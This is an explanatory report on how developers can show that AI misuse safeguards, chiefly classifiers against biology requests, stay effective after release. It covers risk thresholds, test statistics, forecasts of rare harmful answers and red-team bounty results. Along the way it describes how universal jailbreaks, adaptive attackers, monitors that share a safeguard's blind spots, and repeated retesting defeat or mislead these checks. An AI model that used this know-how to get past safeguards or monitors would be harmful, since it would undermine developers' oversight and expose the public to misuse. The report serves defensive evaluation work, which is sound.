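# How AI developers can show that safeguards stay effective after deployment

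## What has to be shown, and why a test at release is not enough

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's dangerous capabilities from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They run classifiers, separate programs that read each request or answer and block the ones that look harmful. They also ban accounts and isolate models from outside networks. The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests commercial models before and after release. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides measures against misuse into three kinds. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time.

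AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that four companies say their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology, and that they rely on safeguards to address the risk. A developer in that position can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do harm. Its case for release depends on the safeguards working, both at release and months later.

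There is little evidence that frontier AI safeguards stay effective after deployment. Engineers in older industries know the limits of their controls because they have run them for years. For frontier AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence "severely limited", since many of the controls are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. Companies do publish figures, but each describes one set of questions at one date. For example, Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological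 Weaponization* (2026).

### From a risk tolerance to a threshold

Someone has to decide what "enough" means before anyone can judge whether a safeguard works well enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit method for doing this. The paper was written mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI and borrows from aviation and nuclear power.

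The starting point is a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally it combines a probability and a severity per unit of time. If the severity can't be quantified, the tolerance can instead limit the probability of a described scenario, such as a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a much stricter tolerance for aviation, accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator sets a tolerance for AI, so developers set their own implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is.

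Developers can't directly measure the yearly probability of disaster from day to day, so Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into pairs of things that developers can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal of how much risk there is. It is usually a capability of the model, but it can also be something outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable signal of how well the safeguards work. Once the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must meet a threshold of its own. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a particular grade of protection against theft, with the aim of keeping the chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1% a year.

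A risk model connects the numbers by describing, step by step, how a capability leads to harm and estimating the probability of each step. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer has to take the safeguard's performance as given and vary the model's capability. If the required KCI threshold cannot be met, development has to stop until better controls exist.

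After release, the model's capability is already available and the risk tolerance is unchanged, so any loss of safeguard performance adds risk above that tolerance. The requirement can also become stricter even if the safeguard stays the same, because better tools built around a model can make it more capable.

Companies act on risk indicators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the company's threshold for help with cyberattacks but triggered an early alert for it, and that Google responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner. Because that alert tracked the model's risk, developers need a separate signal to detect a fall in a safeguard's performance.

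The scheme's designers acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. A safeguard can therefore meet a badly chosen threshold for years while risk remains too high. The risk indicators are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models have rapidly reached the top of the public biology benchmarks, but it is unclear what this implies for actual risk.

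### A classifier with a 1% threshold

Take a hypothetical classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests. Its developer has worked out from a risk model that it may miss at most 1% of harmful attempts. That 1% is the efficacy threshold, the minimum performance the safeguard must keep. Before release the developer tests the classifier and measures a miss rate of 0.5%. (The developer also has to watch the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, since a classifier that blocks everything misses nothing and is useless.)

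On paper the classifier passes with half its allowance to spare. Whether it really does depends on what counts as one attempt.

Suppose that in one month 1,000 people send 10,000 harmful requests between them and 50 requests get through. The same log supports quite different miss rates:

| What counts as one attempt | Attempts | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
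| One person, if the 50 misses went to 50 people | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| One person, if all 50 misses went to the same person | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The classifier meets its threshold if we count by request, but if we count by person, it either fails by a factor of five or passes by a factor of ten, even though it behaves the same way in each case.

Persistence has a similar effect. If each request has an independent chance *m* of getting through, a person who sends *n* requests gets at least one answer with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. At *m* = 0.5%, this probability is about 5% after ten requests and 39% after a hundred, and it passes one half at the 139th. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their later requests probably have a higher chance of getting through.

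One answer may be of little use, however. A dangerous project might need five separate answers, each of which has to get through on the first try. If the safeguard's misses were independent, the chance of getting all five would be about three in a trillion. That figure can't be trusted, because misses are not independent. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of wording requests that defeats a safeguard on nearly all harmful questions of a kind, can use it to get all five answers.

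Campos and colleagues suggest two KCIs for safeguards of this type: a score on a jailbreak benchmark during testing and the number of jailbroken interactions per month during deployment. The benchmark score is a rate, while the monthly number is a count, which grows with traffic even when the rate does not. A KCI should use the same unit as the risk model. For the hypothetical classifier, an attempt is one harmful request, read together with the conversation before it, because the classifier evaluates each request in that context. The 1% must therefore come from a risk model that already accounts for repeated attempts.

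### Why the miss rate moves after release

The 0.5% was measured on one version of the classifier, protecting one version of the model, against the requests that the testers thought of. The classifier, the model and the requests all change after deployment.

New attacks are the obvious reason a safeguard can become less effective after release. Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of attacks, and the developer can accept a miss rate of at most 1%. If somebody finds a wording that always gets through, the overall miss rate reaches 1% as soon as about one attempt in 200 uses it. The developer cannot simply test for this in advance. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that measuring resilience to novel attacks is an active research area, and for that reason declines to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards.

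When the number of attackers grows, more harmful requests get through even if the classifier's miss rate stays the same. If harmful requests double from 10,000 to 20,000 a month and the miss rate stays at 0.5%, 100 get through instead of 50. Suppose the risk model allowed a 1% miss rate because it assumed 10,000 requests a month and tolerated 100 misses. At 20,000 requests, the same tolerance requires a miss rate of 0.5%, so the classifier has no margin left. With more people trying, someone will probably also find the next new wording sooner.

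The developer's own updates can also weaken safeguards, and after each one the system in use is no longer the one tested at release. A new model may write answers unlike those the classifier learned to recognise. A classifier retrained to wrongly flag biologists less often may let more harmful content through, since lowering the false alarm rate tends to raise the miss rate.

New products can bypass the classifier even when the classifier itself has not changed. A developer may offer the same model through a chat application, a programming interface and other companies' platforms, with different safeguards on each. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore calls for developers to report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, instead of once per model. The overall miss rate depends on coverage, the share of traffic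 on which the safeguard is running. If the classifier runs on a share *c* of harmful requests and misses a share *m* of those, and nothing else stops the remainder, the overall miss rate is 1 − *c*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.5%, coverage of 99.5% gives an overall miss rate of about 1%. People who want dangerous answers will move to the product that gives them, so a product with few ordinary users can receive well over 0.5% of the harmful requests.

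The same arithmetic applies to configuration faults, which take effect faster. If an engineer's mistake switches the classifier off for four hours in a 30-day month with steady traffic, the miss rate is 100% during those hours but averages about 1.05% over the month.

No release test, however large, could have caught the four hours, because the test ran with the classifier on. A larger test would only measure more precisely how the system behaved on the day of the test. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) holds that even for conventional software, testing alone is insufficient when people need very high confidence, and that they also need a thorough understanding of the system's internal design and operation. That understanding is hard to supply for a classifier that learned its rules from examples.

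### "It will hold" and "we will notice"

SaferAI later turned the Campos scheme into a checklist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied 65 criteria to the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. One criterion covers evidence from before release: the company should justify in advance that its safeguards are sufficient, for instance with experiments showing that a given amount of refusal training reaches 99.9% resistance to jailbreaks. Criterion 3.2.2.1 covers what comes afterwards, and no company scored above 50% on it. It makes three demands:

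1. The company describes systematic, ongoing monitoring that tracks the effectiveness of its safeguards continuously, so that the KCI threshold "will be met, when required".
2. It justifies that "threshold detection will fit within suitable confidence levels".
3. It uses failure mode analysis, a methodical search for the specific ways in which something can stop working, or another method that minimises the chance of failure.

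The title of the criterion asks for a justification that KCI thresholds "will not be crossed unnoticed". That is not the same thing as a threshold that will be met. A company could meet its threshold for years with no monitoring at all, by luck. Another could suffer a breach, a period in which true performance is worse than the threshold, and catch it within the hour. The criterion runs together two claims, "the safeguard will stay above its threshold" and "if it falls below, we will notice in time". (For the hypothetical classifier, staying above the threshold means keeping the miss rate at or under 1%.)

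A claim that safeguards will stay above the required level is a forecast. To defend it, the developer has to bound what attackers will invent and how many of them there will be, and promise that its own engineers will not misconfigure anything. The AI Security Institute asks for such a forecast, in the form of a justification that safeguards satisfy their requirements and will continue to do so. But it asks developers to base that justification partly on a plan for regular reassessment, which is meant to detect when safeguards no longer meet those requirements.

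A developer can defend the claim that it will notice when a safeguard fails, even when it cannot defend a forecast that the safeguard will keep working. The monitor only has to detect that the miss rate has risen, not why, so an attack nobody has thought of and a typing error in a configuration file can set off the same alarm. The developer can also test the alarm by switching the classifier off on a test account, sending harmful requests it has already labelled, and timing how long the alarm takes. It can repeat this test every week, but it cannot test the safeguard against attacks that don't exist yet.

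The developer should use the risk model to put a number on "in time". At 10,000 harmful requests a month, the 1% threshold allows 100 misses. If the classifier fails completely, about 333 harmful requests get through each day, and the month's allowance is gone in about seven hours. If the miss rate instead drifts up to 2%, the allowance lasts fifteen days. The detection delay, the time between the start of a breach and the alarm, can therefore be far longer for a slow drift than for a sudden failure. In both cases, the developer must also finish the repair before the allowance runs out.

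Noticing a safeguard failure is no defence if a single answer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Any delay is then too long, so the developer again needs the forecast or must not release the model. Stelling and colleagues make a related point about frontier AI in general, that some harms could be irreversible and leave little opportunity to learn from mistakes.

The monitor can also miss what the safeguard misses. If the developer checks its traffic with a second classifier much like the one doing the blocking, a wording that gets past one may well get past the other, and the dashboard will keep showing 0.5% while the true rate climbs. Engineers call a single event that disables several protections at once a common-cause failure. This risk is the reason to apply failure mode analysis to the monitoring as well as to the safeguard, which the criterion's wording permits but does not explicitly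 mention.

Outsiders who find and report weaknesses in safeguards offer some protection against a shared blind spot, but they have few ways to report them. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete channel for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of these companies before release, yet even his team finds that companies listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. Governments are hardly better prepared. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable model to the general public in 2026, some feared that people could get around its safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials improvising and raising their concerns through informal channels.

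## How much confidence a fixed set of tests can give

The developer of the hypothetical biology classifier measured a miss rate of 0.5% against a threshold of 1%. That figure means little without the number of test prompts. If the developer found one miss in 200 prompts, the true miss rate could still be more than 2%. Ten misses in 2,000 prompts would also give 0.5%, but that result would be unlikely if the true rate were above 0.85%.

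### Counting clean tests

Start with a test that finds no misses. Suppose the classifier's true miss rate is *p*, and the developer draws *n* harmful prompts independently from the population of requests that the classifier will face in use. The classifier stops each prompt with probability 1 − *p*, so it stops all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the miss rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

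(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving for *n* gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The developer needs 299 tests without a miss to support a limit of 1%, and 2,995 to support 0.1%. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the upper bound after *n* tests without a miss is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true miss rate were 1% or more, a run of 299 tests would find no misses at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this classifier's miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low miss rate was before testing.

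If the test does find misses, the developer can use the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper bound after *k* misses is the value of *p* at which *k* misses or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

Σ (*i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* prompts out of *n*. Each miss makes the 1% limit more expensive to support:

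| Misses found | Tests needed for an upper bound of 1% | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

Five misses in 1,000 tests, a measured rate of 0.5%, give an upper bound of about 1.05% and narrowly fail. (Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, with 2.5% in each tail. On that convention a clean test needs 368 prompts, so a developer should state which one it used.)

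Good safeguards can also fail small tests. A classifier whose true miss rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, gets through 299 prompts without a miss only 22% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it can miss up to twelve and still pass, which happens about 79% of the time. A developer that can run only the small test will therefore often see a sound classifier fail and be tempted to run the test again.

### Retests, paraphrases and bad graders

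A pass is weaker evidence when the developer can rerun the test after failing. If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, each run of 299 prompts has a 5% chance of showing no misses. A developer that makes up to ten fresh attempts has a 40% chance of at least one such run, and anyone who sees only that run will mistake it for strong evidence. The developer can avoid this problem by fixing the number of prompts in advance and pooling all the results. Ten runs of 299 then become one run of 2,990, in which a classifier with a 1% miss rate would miss about 30. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that repeated prompting and selective use of a model's outputs raise the same problem, and points to methods that stay valid no matter when testing stops. Those methods matter most for monitoring after release.

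Patching has a similar effect, though it seems more legitimate. A team finds two misses, adds those prompts to the classifier's training data, runs the same set again and reports zero. The second run mostly shows that the classifier has learned the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a fix to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. For a classifier, this means that the count of clean tests goes back to zero after each patch, and the next 299 prompts have to be new.

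The formula also requires independent prompts, but test writers often create many prompts by rewording a small number of questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 7,725 prompts, made up of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. The paper uses them to forecast risk and does not give this kind of bound, but suppose a developer ran a set built the same way and saw no misses. If all 7,725 prompts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.04%. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on all 25 wordings of a query, the developer has effectively run 309 tests, and the bound is 0.97%.

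Most real cases lie in between. A standard approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per query and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same query. With 25 wordings and a correlation of 0.2, the 7,725 prompts are equivalent to about 1,330 independent ones, and the bound is 0.23%. A run with no misses gives no information about *ρ*, so the developer has to estimate it from another test in which misses did occur, or count queries instead of prompts.

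Then there is the grader, the person or (more often) the model that decides whether each answer was harmful. A grader can overlook a harmful answer or mark a harmless one as harmful. Let *s* be the share of true misses that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of successfully stopped prompts that it wrongly records as misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the grader will report a rate *a* = *sm* + *f*(1 − *m*). Rearranging gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test:

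*m* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the grader reports 25 misses in 5,000 tests, or 0.5%. When the developer checked the grader by hand, it recognised 30 of 50 true misses, so *s* is 60%, and mistook one of 1,000 stopped prompts for a miss, so *f* is 0.1%. The corrected miss rate is therefore 0.4/59.9, or 0.67%. The classifier still passes, but by a much smaller margin.

The check on the grader was itself a small test, though. The 95% interval for one error in 1,000 extends up to about 0.56%, which is above the 0.5% miss rate the grader reported, so false alarms could account for all 25 misses. The interval for 30 out of 50 extends down to 45%. If the grader catches only 45% of real misses and records almost no false ones, the true miss rate is 1.1% and the classifier fails. When misses are this rare, a developer has to know the grader's false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of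 a percentage point for the correction to be very useful.

If the grader recognises only 60% of true misses, the developer needs 498 tests with no recorded misses, instead of 299, to support the 1% limit.

Labelling is also hard in fields with far better instruments. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study monitors that decide when a self-driving car should intervene. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that does not prove braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked. Their statistical model does not account for uncertainty about these labels.

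### Very low miss rates

With honest accounting, a developer can test a threshold of a 1% miss rate in an afternoon. But that threshold is far too lax if a single answer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the developer of the biology classifier will accept a 1% chance per year that even one harmful request gets through, and still expects 10,000 harmful requests a month. The miss rate per request must then be about one in 12 million, and supporting that figure takes about 36 million tests without a miss.

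Safety engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers took over flight controls and railway signalling. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for a time *t*₀ without failure. They concluded that, for this observer, the probability that the program survives a further time *t* is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of another thousand, but only about a one in a thousand chance of another million. In their examples, someone who concludes after a thousand hours of failure-free testing that the program has even odds of lasting a million must have thought the odds were almost even before the test began.

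They attribute the problem to a shortage of evidence, which they do not expect better statistics to fix. Some faults are too rare to show up in testing. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software against a common requirement for aircraft, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the average wait to 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems,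 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception that might apply to AI safeguards. If a system rarely receives inputs but testers can run each one quickly, testing takes far less time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, it takes 16 days. A classifier is much closer to this case than flight control software is, because a developer can run it on millions of prompts in parallel.

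The obstacle is writing and grading the tests, not the computing time needed to run them. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the test. For the biology classifier, somebody would have to write 36 million independent and realistic dangerous requests. The grader would also have to be almost perfect, because one that wrongly recorded a miss once in a million prompts would report about 36 misses from a flawless classifier.

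Stacking safeguards does not get round the limit either. Two classifiers that each miss one request in 3,500 would together miss about one in 12 million if their failures were independent. Roughly 10,000 tests without a miss would support the figure for each classifier, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt it even for programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. They mention that under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors may never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

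### Adding what the developer knew beforehand

A developer whose classifier passes all *n* tests usually has other evidence that it works. The developer may have designed it carefully or seen similar classifiers do well. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. Before testing, the developer states a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and then updates it with the results. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which people tend to choose for mathematical convenience.

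Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini helped develop, responds to this difficulty and to some of the pessimism of 1993. The assessor states only the part of the prior that evidence can support. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for self-driving cars. In it, the assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal *ε*, and a floor below which the failure rate could not credibly lie. Infinitely many priors fit that description. The result is the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

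Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two failure rates. After *n* tests with no failures, one of these is the goal *ε* itself and the other lies just above the required limit *p*, so the assessor can claim to be under the limit with confidence

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Applied to the biology classifier, with a limit of 1% and a goal of 0.1%, the formula gives these requirements:

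| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 479 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

These figures are not strictly comparable with the 299 above, because 95% here is the probability that the miss rate is under the limit. Still, prior evidence clearly reduces the number of tests needed, but only if it is good.

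A miss adds more to the required number of tests than it does in the classical calculation. For the assessor with 80% prior confidence and a floor of one miss in 100,000, a single miss raises the requirement from 173 tests to 845. The classical calculation requires 473 tests with one miss. The stated prior allows for the possibility that a good classifier's miss rate is right at the floor. A miss would then be so unlikely from a good classifier that it would be strong evidence against the classifier being good.

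All of this depends on *θ*. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as hoped. Makers of nuclear protection systems can try to do this, but developers of AI safeguards mostly can't, because so few safeguards have a sustained record in use. If *θ* comes from the design team's optimism instead, the calculated confidence only reflects that optimism.

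In its basic form, the method also assumes that the failure rate is constant and the tests are independent. Extensions relax both assumptions. Zhao and colleagues have a version for a system that has changed, which requires a defensible belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad found that failure logs that don't separate misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

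Prior evidence doesn't make it practical to demonstrate very low rates either. To show that the rate is below the limit of one in 12 million, an assessor who is already 80% confident that it is ten times lower than the limit would still need about 21 million clean tests, instead of 36 million.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

Every calculation so far treats a test prompt as either stopped or missed. But a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each prompt has a probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. Measuring it helps a developer even when no test prompt has produced a harmful answer, because it shows how close each one came.

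Their question is how high the highest elicitation probability will be among the many prompts that a model receives after release. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the top of a distribution often follows a simple pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts with a score above *ψ*, then for high scores

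log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast score for the worst of *n* prompts, *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by a constant factor. For example, if a fitted line shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is then about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer whose 1,000 test prompts all failed to elicit the behavior would learn from this forecast that it is likely to appear as the number of prompts grows.

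To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared them with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but doesn't count other answers that would also be useful.

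Over all these settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Larger tests gave better forecasts, and the share rose to 86% when the team used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, against 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were minute, so the errors look small in absolute terms (under 0.02), but the bad forecasts still matter to a safety argument. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

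A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. The team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the team correctly forecast when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. A forecast based on only ten scores can shift by chance, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line begins. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas deployed models receive billions of prompts. The most important limit is that they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source.

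Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when the conditions do not hold. The forecast depends on the line staying straight out to deployment scale and on the test containing the kinds of prompt that will do worst. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release, the forecast does not account for it. They tried the forecast on real user prompts labeled "toxic", scoring each by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one split, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, although it extended to only about eight times the size of the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports reliable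 forecasts with a related method, but it used 30% of its prompts to predict the other 70%, so it extrapolated very little.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst scores fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a toy game where users try to extract a password, but only about threefold on the toxic prompts, where they kept changes to the model as small as possible. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

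### Attackers choose their prompts

The main objection to a fixed test is that it bounds only an average, even if it has millions of independent prompts and a perfect grader. Every bound in this section limits the share of prompts that get through when they are drawn at random from a given population, but an attacker looks for the prompt most likely to succeed. A classifier that meets its 1% threshold may stop 99.5% of wordings every time and let the other 0.5% through every time. A random draw finds one of those wordings once in 200 attempts on average. An attacker who has found one will use it for every request, so the classifier's miss rate for that attacker is 100%.

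The password game shows how easily a small test can miss such prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum gave each password a set of ordinary attempts and a few that a program had optimised against the model. The optimised attempts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

A developer could instead draw its test prompts from real attacks, but past attacks may not represent the ones it will face after release. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage will be representative of future usage for many kinds of risk. Their experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt, though, and they acknowledge that real ones may adjust their prompts to the model. Past usage may well be representative for people who ask plainly and give up when refused. A sample of last year's attacks, however, consists largely of wordings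 that worked against last year's safeguards. Once a new classifier blocks those wordings, attackers switch to others. The developer would need to sample these new attacks, which don't exist yet because they depend on the classifier it is about to release.

Developers can search for the worst prompts directly instead of waiting for a random sample to include one. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss real ones if it is directed at the wrong kinds of prompts. Unlike a random sample, however, it measures how much skilled effort it took to find a prompt that gets past the safeguards.

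## What adversarial testing shows about a threshold

To search for the worst prompts, a developer uses a red team, people or systems that try to defeat a safeguard so that the developer can measure and repair its weaknesses. The team's success rate is not very informative by itself, because a team may fail thousands of times before it finds a universal jailbreak. It is more useful to know how much time, money and expertise the team needed to find the jailbreak.

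A developer can therefore state a second threshold in terms of effort. For the biology classifier, the threshold might be that experts need at least 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The developer also has to specify who counts as an expert, what they may know about the safeguard, and how many dangerous questions the jailbreak must answer and in how much detail. The AI Security Institute (AISI) favours this approach. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer who has used a risk model to convert effort into risk could set thresholds on such measurements and use them to decide whether to release a model.

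If each hour of searching has the same small chance of success, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to prompts. A team that finds nothing in *H* hours can claim, with 95% confidence, that the average time needed to find a jailbreak is at least about *H*/3. To support its 100-hour threshold, the developer of the biology classifier needs 300 hours of searching without a jailbreak, or 474 hours if the team finds one. But even if the average is 100 hours, one search in twenty will succeed within about five hours.

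Finding a jailbreak is much firmer evidence than failing to find one. A team that finds a jailbreak in six hours has shown that six hours can be enough, while a team that finds nothing in 300 hours has set a lower bound only for attackers like its own testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tries to compensate for attackers who may put in much more effort than its testers. The company gives its red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

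An average refusal rate also doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a test in which the attacker can make repeated attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card reports results by the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI ran this test on the model without the classifiers that protect it in use, so the results cover only one of the system's safeguards.

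### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has published detailed results from bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for each weakness they find. The bounties tested a safeguard made up of two classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A language model writes training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

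Anthropic recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part. They had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic told them how the system was built and let most of them resubmit once after feedback. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that this may be too high because they calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours.

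None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Nine included answers to more than six questions at that level. When the graders required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. Using the low estimate of hours spent, this result supports an average of more than 1,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak, at least for this group of searchers.

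However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to use. The result also depended on the question. Answers to the easiest one appeared in more than 30 reports, but answers to the hardest appeared in only four. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the scoring method instead of getting around the classifiers, so some of the high scores probably overstate how useful the answers were.

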